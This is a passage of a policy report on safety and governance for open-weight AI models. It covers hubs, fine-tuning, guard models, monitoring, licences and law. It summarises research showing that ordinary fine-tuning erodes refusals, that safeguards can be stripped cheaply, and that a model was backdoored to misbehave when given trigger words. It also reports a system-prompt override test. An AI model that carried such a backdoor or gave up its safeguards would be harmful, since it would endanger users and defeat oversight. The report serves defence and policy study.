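People who discover harm often know little about the model that caused it. Medeiros and colleagues cite nearly 90 schools in 28 countries that have reported students using nudify tools on classmates since 2023. If one of these schools finds the images on a social network, the network can delete them, but neither may know which app made them, let alone which open model the app used. The hub that distributes the model may never hear about the case. A watermark could link the image to the model, as could an app developer who recorded which model it had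 used and passed on complaints.

Regular reports from hubs would help outsiders judge whether moderation works. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that hubs publish figures on use and rule violations. It would be especially useful to know how long a harmful model stayed up and how many people downloaded it before the hub removed it.

### What removal achieves

Srikumar and colleagues recommend that developers and hubs decide in advance when they would stop hosting a model or change its licence.

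Withdrawing a model achieves little if the hub allows someone else to upload it again. In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model it had published, from Hugging Face. Other users uploaded a copy to the same site, and early in 2025 Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than three million monthly downloads of the model.

Even when a hub enforces a ban, people can upload the files to another hub. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites reporting by the technology news site 404 Media that users had re-uploaded deepfake models from Civitai to Hugging Face. Hubs could share digital signatures of the files they remove, which would let them recognise exact copies automatically. But slightly altering a file would change its signature, so hubs would also need the slower comparisons of weights.

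Civitai's ban on models of real people is the best available test of what removal can do. Medeiros and colleagues found that 4chan discussion of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, and suggest that some of the trade had moved there. Their data began in June, after the ban, so they could not compare the rise with activity before the ban. But users described the change. One wrote that people now had to make private replacements for the celebrity LoRAs Civitai had banned, and could not find LoRAs of two particular women.

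Guides that 4chan users shared linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 women, compared with more than 34,000 "Celebrity" models on Civitai a few months earlier. Users shared other LoRAs elsewhere, so supply fell by less than those figures suggest. But people could no longer find a model of a particular woman by searching a popular website.

Asking another user to make the images rarely worked either. Of 17,702 such requests on 4chan, only 62 received a reply with an image or other material. The ban therefore probably stopped some people who wanted a ready-made model and would not learn to make one. Others could use the guides, the private groups and the nudify apps, and anyone who had downloaded a LoRA before May 2025 could keep using it.

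## What can adapters and application developers do?

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an organisation take on the safety tasks for which it has much better information or ability than others in the value chain. For accidents and reckless use, that organisation is usually the adapter or the application developer. A tutoring company, for example, might weaken an ordinary model's safeguards by accident, or offer a model to teenagers without a filter. Hubs are unlikely to notice, because they look for models that someone has altered for a bad purpose. The company can notice, because it knows what the model is for and can see what users ask, and it can change its product the same day.

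### How harmless training weakens refusals

An adapter can damage a model's safeguards without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on public collections of ordinary questions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the responses were. After one pass through Alpaca, one of these collections, the share of responses with the most harmful rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

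Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied 150 fine-tuned versions of two small models. Ordinary training data made the models more harmful in every case. Training a model on its own answers to the same questions did far less damage, so the damage seems to come mostly from new content or a new style of answering. The amount of damage also varied by chance. One Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples. An adapter who trains and tests a model once may therefore get a misleading result.

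The losses can be much larger in medicine. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,100 dangerous medical questions, many of which looked like professional enquiries. The table compares the original 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 with three medical versions.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
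| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Aloe Beta | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

Medical training can do less damage than this, as the second row shows. The result also depends on the test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training had made UltraMedical safer but had made Aloe and two other models less safe. That study tested models controlling a robot attendant, so its result may have little bearing on models that answer patients. Using a larger model does not solve the problem either. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations in Japanese, medical training lowered the safety score of a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights more than that of one with 8 billion.

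Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, examined published models and found that eight relatives of a small Llama model scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the official chat version. That average overstates how much safety is lost by accident, because the eight included a version with deliberately weakened refusals and the model from before Meta's chat training. One derivative scored 6 points higher on safety than the official version, and a group of Qwen derivatives showed no average drop.

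An adapter who checks only whether the new model performs its intended task can miss that fine-tuning has weakened its safeguards. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning of image models often left picture quality the same or better while harmful behaviour returned.

### Preventing and repairing the loss

The simplest precaution is to mix examples of good refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to the Alpaca data, which cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-rated responses from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better, and the rate stayed well above the original model's 5.5%. Removing toxic examples is not enough either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards, and a toxicity filter would not remove any of them.

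Adapters can also change the training method. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune a model while preserving the internal patterns involved in refusals. In tests that included medical questions, models trained this way kept high refusal rates. Ordinary LoRA training gave slightly better results on the new task but reduced refusals more. For a clinic, keeping the refusals is probably worth the slightly weaker task performance.

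Han and Takahashi's method repairs a model's safety after fine-tuning. It compares the original model's internal activity on different kinds of prompt to find a "safety direction", then adds a small set of weights that shifts the fine-tuned model in that direction. The adapter doesn't need to train the model further and can remove the patch if it causes trouble. On the Llama models, the patch raised safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss from fine-tuning, with little effect on general ability or unnecessary refusals. On the Qwen models, safety gains came with a larger drop in general ability and a larger rise in unnecessary refusals. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch would stop a determined attacker, and they warn that publishing safety directions could also help people weaken a model's refusals.

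After any of these steps, the adapter has to test the model again. Even a good test can miss a hidden flaw in a model from a stranger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a prompt contained three "magic words". The model gave the worst-rated response to 4.2% of harmful prompts without the words and 63.3% with them. A company that downloads someone else's derivative therefore needs to know who made it and how.

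### Two kinds of guard model

Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to sort messages into fixed categories of harm. It labels a user's message or the main model's answer as safe or unsafe, and adds a category if unsafe. The output is about three tokens long, so the check is fast.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about whether content breaks the operator's own written policy. A clinic could allow questions about overdose symptoms but send questions about lethal doses to a nurse, and it could change that rule without retraining the model. Staff can also check the model's reasoning, although OpenAI warns that it can contain invented claims.

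Tests of guard models often report an F1 score, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall (R) is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags. Suppose a guard flags 120 messages, 80 of them harmful, and misses another 20 harmful ones. P is about 67%, R is 80%, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 73%.

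The table combines results from *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which covers more than ten languages, and *RealGuard* (2026), which reports F1 scores for harmful requests. Each paper introduces a rival guard model. The last column comes from *TRACE* (2026). Results for Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are for its more permissive setting.

| Guard model | Average score across languages | F1 on harmful requests | Delay per check | Accepts the operator's own categories |
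|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion weights) | 75.2 | 68.8 | 29 ms | No |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 63.3 | 65.5 | 62 ms | No |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 87.1 | 83.7 | 64 ms | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20b version) | 84.7 | – | – | Yes |

The newer Llama Guard did worse than the older one in both tests, so a company shouldn't assume that the latest version is the best. A larger model isn't necessarily better either. In *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026), a Llama Guard 3 model with 1 billion weights caught 76% of attacks and needed less than a gigabyte of memory, while the 8-billion-weight version caught 33%.

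Following several written policies at once is harder. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got every label right for 46.3% of items and the smaller one for 43.6%. This is a strict measure, since a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only about 47% of the time if its errors were independent. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

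The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed. AI Viewer's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* listed a hosted price of $0.075 per million input tokens in April 2026. If each check used 2,000 tokens of policy and conversation, 1,000 checks would cost about 15 cents, plus a charge for the model's reasoning. Delay may be a bigger problem than cost. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its own reasoning model should examine, and sometimes lets that model finish after the user has seen the answer. A late check may suit a forum, but a patient could act on a wrong dose before the check finishes.

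### The cost of false alarms

Li and colleagues also tested guard models on their dangerous medical questions and on 1,000 harmless ones from medical exams. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model caught 98.6% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocked 7.4% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught 46% of the dangerous questions but wrongly blocked only 0.2% of the harmless ones.

False alarms matter more when dangerous questions are rare. If a clinic receives 1,000 questions a day and five are dangerous, Llama Guard would catch about five and block about 74 harmless ones. Patients word their questions differently from examiners, so the clinic would have to measure its own false-alarm rate. One question Llama Guard wrongly blocked was about drugs to relieve breathing distress in dying patients.

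The reply a user gets after a guard blocks a message also matters. Putting Llama Guard in front of the original Llama 3.1 cut unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe, useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The model had mostly been directing people to help, and the guard replaced those answers with bare refusals. An application developer can avoid much of this harm by sending flagged messages to a nurse or replying with a crisis number.

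*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar choice in a commercial product. A small candidate model took 81 milliseconds per check but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The developers chose one that took 95 milliseconds and approved at least 99%.

### What the developer has to hand over

An adapter can't tell how much safety a model has lost without knowing how safe it was originally. The developer's model card should therefore give test results along with the exact version, settings and, where safe, the test questions, so that others can repeat the tests. It should also state the intended uses, known weaknesses and which protections the download lacks. Barrett and colleagues recommend using model cards to tell companies further down the chain about risks, but allow developers to withhold details, such as security flaws, that would help attackers.

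Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also encourages clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because open models are difficult to monitor after release.

A developer can supply tools as well as documents, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST, the open safety-tools project, helped OpenAI test and document the model, then set up a community for its users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to run it on a server or a local machine.

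Adapters have a duty to document their changes for the next company that uses the model. The model card for a model adapted for medical use should name the original model, describe the added data and report safety scores from before and after the additional training. If the adapter copies the original developer's scores, a clinic may rely on results that don't apply to the adapted model.

### What monitoring can see

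Tests before launch can't cover everything users will ask. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that NIST's AI centre held in 2025 with more than 250 participants, and on a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and wider effects on society.

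An application developer can record requests, answers, delays, complaints and the guard's decisions. These records can show that refusals have doubled since an update, or that people are using a homework tool for medical advice. It is much harder to tell whether an answer was right, because live conversations have no reference answers to check against. The developer also can't reliably tell from logs what a user intended or did afterwards. Pop-up surveys could ask users directly, but one workshop participant expected most people to ignore them and only unhappy users to reply.

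Monitoring can itself cause harm. A therapy app's logs contain some of the most private things its users have written, and the law may prevent the company from sharing them with the model's developer. Participants also mentioned the cost of computing and the difficulty of hiring people who know what to look for. Rao and colleagues mostly collected opinions and published cases, so their report is better evidence of where companies struggle than of how much harm monitoring prevents.

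### Companies that run open models for others

Hosts can log use, run filters and suspend accounts, as Thinking Machines does with its fine-tuning service, but they see only part of what happens. If a clinic's app sends all its patients' questions through one account, the host may spot a dangerous question without knowing who asked it. Suspending the account would cut off every patient, so the host has to ask the clinic to act. The host could check a new customer's identity and planned use before allowing heavy traffic, but a legitimate business can still have a few abusive users.

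Some hosts handle too much text for people to review. Checking Fireworks' 40 trillion tokens a day with gpt-oss-safeguard would cost about $3 million a day at the listed price, excluding the policy text and the model's reasoning. A large host would pay less than that, but would still have good reason to screen everything with a small classifier and use gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slower, only for suspicious cases.

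Standing instructions, which a host can write in the system message, are cheaper but less reliable. OpenAI tested whether a user could trick its gpt-oss models into saying "access granted" when the system message forbade it. The larger model resisted 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%.

There is little public evidence of how well hosts enforce their rules. One participant at the NIST workshops said many organisations were not monitoring whether people fine-tuned models to produce child sexual abuse material. Rao and colleagues cite Klyman's finding that developers publish little about how they respond when users break their rules. Hosts could publish how many accounts they suspend and why, without revealing customers' conversations.

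### A clinic's assistant from start to finish

Suppose a contractor uses Llama 3.1 to build an assistant for a clinic's patients. The assistant should explain leaflets and help patients prepare for appointments, but refer questions about chest pain or dose changes to a nurse. Before fine-tuning the model, the contractor asks it 600 dangerous and 600 ordinary questions, and a nurse grades the answers. About 2% of the answers to the dangerous questions are unsafe.

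The contractor then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 past questions and answers, with names removed, and several hundred examples of how to redirect a patient safely. Three runs with different random seeds produce models that give unsafe answers to 3%, 5% and 9% of the dangerous questions. Because the first model's low rate may be due to chance, the contractor tests it on new questions before choosing it. A shorter test would have been much less useful, because a model with a true rate of 5% could easily give anywhere from one to nine unsafe answers to 100 questions.

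Llama Guard screens every message and answer, and gpt-oss-safeguard checks anything flagged against a two-page policy that the nurses helped write. Messages that fail both checks go to a nurse. As with two-stage filters for training data, the second check reduces false alarms but not misses.

The contractor logs the model version, the guards' labels and what the nurse did, and deletes most conversations after 30 days. Each week a nurse also reads 50 conversations that the guards did not flag, to look for any they should have flagged, because reviewing blocked messages can only uncover false alarms.

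In the sixth week, the nurse finds that the assistant has told a patient that two drugs are safe together when they aren't. The contractor asks the fine-tuned model and the original the same question 20 times each. If only the fine-tuned model got it wrong, the contractor's training would probably be the cause. Both get it wrong, so the error was already in the original model.

That afternoon, the contractor sets the app to send all questions about combining drugs to a nurse. It then reports the fault to the developer, including the model version, the settings and the question, but nothing about the patient. Finding out where to send the report may take some effort. One participant at the NIST workshops asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" The developer can warn other users and correct its next release, but the clinic benefits from the correction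 only if the contractor adopts that release, fine-tunes it and repeats the tests.

### Where small firms fall short

The software in this example is mostly free, and the main expense is skilled people's time. A nurse has to mark thousands of answers, and few small contractors have the tens of thousands of labelled examples that a dedicated classifier needs. They may also lack access to a good existing test, because Li and colleagues plan to share their dangerous medical questions only with qualified researchers. That restriction is sensible, but it could exclude the companies building medical products.

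Language adds to the difficulty. At its highest reasoning setting, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model correctly answered 82% of questions on a general knowledge test in Spanish and 53% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that this test doesn't measure how well the model applies a policy, but a clinic using the guard in Yoruba would still have reason to check it more carefully than one using it in Spanish, and would probably find fewer ready-made tests.

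A developer or host could run a confidential test for many small customers and return only the scores. This would keep the dangerous questions private and spare each firm from writing its own, though someone would have to pay for the testing.

These measures work only if the company wants its product to be safe or a host can require it to be. Someone who downloads Llama to plan a poisoning can run it at home without a guard model, and has no reason to keep logs or report the model's mistakes.

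## What do licences and laws require of each party?

Companies that won't adopt safeguards voluntarily may adopt them if a licence or a law requires it. A licence sets the terms on which a developer lets others use its model. It can forbid particular uses from the day of release, but the developer has to notice a breach and act on it. A government can fine people who never agreed to any terms, if it can identify and reach them.

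### Licences that restrict use

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which were designed for software, let people use, change and sell a model for any purpose. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people adapt and reuse a model only if they avoid certain uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) calls these restrictions behavioural use clauses. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives BLOOM's licence as an example and lists surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses among the uses that such licences prohibit.

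Meta wrote its own licence for Llama and attached an acceptable-use policy. The policy forbids, among other things, developing weapons, exploiting children and practising medicine or law without a professional licence.

| Licence | Forbids harmful uses? | Commercial conditions | What someone who shares a modified version must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | No | None | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
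| Apache 2.0 | No | None | Include the licence, keep notices and mark changed files |
| BLOOM's RAIL licence | Yes | None | Pass on the use restrictions |
| Llama 4 | Yes | Separate licence for companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out | Include the licence, display "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama" |

Use restrictions are common but far from universal. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) examined 1.7 million model pages on Hugging Face and found that almost 650,000 stated a licence. Of those, 61.5% had an open-source licence and 12.1% a RAIL licence, which restricts use. The restrictions varied because organisations had added, removed and reworded clauses, so a company that merges two restricted models may have to follow two different sets of restrictions.

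Licence restrictions matter more when measured by downloads than by number of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences without use restrictions were losing download share, mainly to licences with acceptable-use policies.

Some developers think these policies do little good. The Japanese project LLM-jp chose Apache 2.0 for its latest models. Its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore the licence, while responsible users have to work out what unfamiliar terms allow. This argument is strong for criminals but weaker for reckless use, because a company whose lawyers read Llama's policy might drop a plan to have the model give medical advice unsupervised.

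The Swiss developers of Apertus tried to combine the two approaches. They released version 1.5 under Apache 2.0 but require people who download it from Hugging Face to accept an acceptable-use policy first, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). However, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that it leaves no room for limits on later use. People who get the model from another user are also never asked to accept the policy.

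### Who can enforce a licence?

Usually only the developer can enforce a licence. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake has no claim under the image model's licence, even if it forbids deepfakes, because she isn't a party to it.

If someone breaks a model's licence, the developer can sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that a person who breaks the conditions of an open-source software licence can be liable for infringement. But *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* points out that copyright requires a human author, and a computer calculates a model's weights. No court has settled whether weights qualify for copyright, and the paper considers them less likely to qualify than source code.

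Whether a developer can act against people who get a model second-hand may depend on whether copyright covers the weights. Suppose Ana accepts a developer's terms, downloads a model and posts a copy on another site. Ben downloads that copy and uses it for fraud. If the weights are under copyright, the developer may have a claim against Ben, because he needed permission to copy them. If they aren't, the developer probably has a contract claim against Ana but none against Ben, because he never agreed to the terms.

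The developer would also have to find Ben. It has no logs of what he did, and a fingerprint in the weights would show only which model he used. Even if it found him, it would have little to gain from an expensive lawsuit.

No reported court case appears to have enforced a use restriction against someone who misused an open-weight model. The best-known disputes concern credit. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An independent developer found the connection within hours in responses from Cursor's API, according to Yuskeselieva's *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*. A Cursor co-founder called the omission a mistake, and Moonshot described the arrangement as "an authorized commercial partnership". Days later, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, the Japanese company Rakuten launched a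 model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original MIT licence file, though keeping that text is almost the only thing the licence requires.

In both cases, outsiders noticed because the product was public and the company was well known. Neither condition applies when someone runs an altered model at home.

### Do the restrictions survive in derivatives?

RAIL, Llama and similar licences require developers who adapt a model to pass on the licence terms, but they often don't. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developer dropped restrictive clauses by applying a permissive licence.

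*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that licences written specifically for AI models, including those that prohibit uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. The two studies' figures can't be compared directly. Jewitt and colleagues give the share of all steps that lost restrictions, and many models have none to lose, while *Don't Trust the Label* gives the share of restricted models whose type of licence survived.

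Models often lose licence restrictions before anyone builds an application with them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models on Hugging Face and found that when a derivative's licence differed from its parent's, the change was usually from Gemma, Llama or RAIL terms towards permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence required anyone sharing a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which also restricted sexually explicit uses. A developer who relabelled a Gemma derivative as MIT would have hidden that restriction from the next user.

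These studies measure how models are labelled and provide little evidence of how people use them. A missing clause doesn't prove that anyone used the model for surveillance, and many people who adapted a model may have left the default licence in place. The missing restriction may also still be legally binding. But a small company that reads "MIT" on a derivative has no reason to look further, so it gets no warning from the licence against a reckless use.

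Better tools could solve some of these problems for people who want to comply. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically display the licences of the models and datasets that a project depends on.

### Kimi K3's licence

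Moonshot's licences have become more restrictive, but mainly to protect its income. In July 2025, it added one paragraph to the MIT licence for Kimi K2, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" (quoted in Willison, 2026). ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, still classes this licence as permissive (*Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*), so a company that checked only the category would miss the condition.

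Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 under a custom licence that permits use, modification and distribution but keeps a branding requirement for large products. A company that sells access to K3 as a cloud service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million a year. The blog Interconnected called this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Z.ai later set the threshold 500 times higher in its licence for GLM-5.3 and asked for a security review.

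TechInformed reports that K3's conditions do not apply to internal use, in which no third party gets access to the model, its outputs or its underlying capabilities. A hospital could therefore use K3 to summarise records for its own staff without an agreement. Putting K3 in an app for patients would not count as internal use, but the hospital would still have no obligations to Moonshot unless it crossed one of the thresholds.

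The hosting clause could improve safety because it gives Moonshot a list of the large companies that run K3 for others, and Moonshot could ask them to monitor for abuse in return for permission. Moonshot would have no such leverage over someone running K3 privately.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies different rules to general-purpose models and the systems companies build with them. Article 53 requires a model's developer to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

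A developer is exempt from the documentation and information duties if it uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information. The developer still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The Apertus developers, for example, have published a summary that follows the Commission's template and a document on transparency and copyright.

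Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research, restrict users above a certain size or require a separate commercial agreement. On that reading, Llama 4's threshold of 700 million users and K3's hosting clause would disqualify both models. The guidelines accept narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. A developer could therefore add a carefully written safety clause to a licence without losing the exemption, but not a clause to protect revenue.

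The EU AI Act does not exempt a model with "systemic risk" from its requirements, even if the model's licence is fully open. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer must then run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of this work before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

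An adapter becomes the legal provider of a new model if its changes are large enough. The Commission's guidelines set the line at one third of the computing power used to train the original:

C_modification > C_original / 3

If the adapter can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The adapter has to document only its own changes.

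Very few adapters will reach this threshold. The longest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. Computing power rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the attack used about 1/1,800 of the original computing power and would have had to be 600 times larger to cross the threshold. Removing refusals takes even less computing power. The rule spares thousands of harmless adapters from paperwork, but computing power is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous.

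The EU's ban on nudification apps and systems for making child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. It applies even to systems released for free, because the AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million.

The ban clearly fits the apps that Medeiros and colleagues found users promoting on Reddit. It applies less obviously to a LoRA of a real woman, because a LoRA is not a finished system. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the hub that distributes the LoRA to give people a way to report illegal content. The hub can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such content and fails to act.

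### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It has no exemption for open models. It defines deploying a model to include letting others modify or copy it, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

By the time they release a model, developers must publish a report that states its intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

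Incident reporting rules are poorly suited to open models. One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. After an open release, almost everyone is authorised to access and modify the weights. A catastrophe caused by the model would still be reportable, but the developer might learn of it from news reports.

SB 53 mostly does not cover people who modify a model after its release. A person or company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, enough computing power to pass the law's threshold. Someone who removes a very large model's refusals in an afternoon therefore has no duties under this law.

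New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, focuses on large frontier developers. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor could check how thoroughly a developer tested an open model before release, which would address a weakness in the worst-case tests that companies run on their own models. However, an audit could not affect copies people had already downloaded.

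### What export controls can reach

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It restored them on 1 July. A similar order about GLM-5.3 would have achieved very little, because Z.ai cannot switch off other people's copies.

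American export rules also generally leave out software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right "chokepoints". The most obvious are advanced chips, unpublished weights and access to models on a company's own servers. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what American suppliers can send to listed companies, including Z.ai (under its former name, Zhipu), but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading what those companies publish.

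If a government tried to stop an American developer from publishing weights, the developer might argue that publication is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but weights are lists of numbers that people can't read, so the case may not help the developer much. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* reports a practical objection from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that restricting American developers would probably not keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

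Li (2026) reported in July, in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, that China was also considering export controls on model weights. Such controls could greatly reduce the supply of new open models, since many of the best come from China, but they would not affect weights already online.

### The House chairmen's proposals

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It makes 12 recommendations and has no legal force. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists five of the proposals:

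- build an American open-weight AI initiative
- set a standard for where models come from
- create an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- evaluate Chinese models systematically

The chairmen compare the situation to the spread of Huawei's equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are harder to trace than equipment because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Outsiders discovered what Cursor's Composer 2 was built on only because someone inspected its responses, which supports that argument. Cursor's developer, Anysphere, was one of three companies the committees examined.

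Another of the three, Airbnb, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day on servers in the United States. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer. Running Qwen on the US servers keeps customers' messages away from Alibaba's servers, so the remaining concern is how the model behaves, which systematic evaluation could help to check.

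These proposals would mostly affect application developers and their customers. A contractor might have to replace Qwen, but criminals could still download GLM-5.3 and, by the committee's own estimate, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing power.

The government had taken narrower steps by the autumn. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described limits on government purchasing instead of a general ban. RedMonk (2026) counted 235 companies that had signed a letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, against restricting open models. Google and OpenAI joined a day after it appeared. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so it has an interest in their success.

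### China's guidance

China released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, following versions in 2024 and 2025. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) criticises closed models for opaque safety rules that outsiders struggle to audit and users can't adjust. It criticises open models because people can remove, weaken or get around their safeguards, and no one can repair every copy. TC260 wants clear safety responsibilities for developers, service providers and users. Tse and colleagues also cite its recommendation that open-source developers and communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who has which security duties.

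The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told an interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could still use it as a standard when supervising companies. The interviewer noted that the new version sets out prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models.

China's Interim Measures of 2023 set binding rules for companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, but they don't cover developers who offer no such service. A company that builds an open model into a chatbot for the public in mainland China therefore has duties that may not apply to a developer that only publishes weights.

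### Duties by party

The table gives the main duties in December 2026. It leaves out voluntary commitments, hubs' own rules and China's framework.

| Party | Under licences | Under law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chooses the terms | EU: copyright policy and training summary, documentation unless exempt, and testing and incident reports for systemic risk. California, and from January New York and Illinois: safety duties for the largest developers |
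| Hub | Keep licence texts with the files | EU: accept reports of illegal content and act on them |
| Adapter | Pass on use restrictions under RAIL and Llama terms | EU: document changes that used more than a third of the original computing power |
| Host | Kimi K3: agreement with Moonshot above $20 million a year. GLM-5.3: security review above $10 billion | US: comply with any export order on access to a hosted model |
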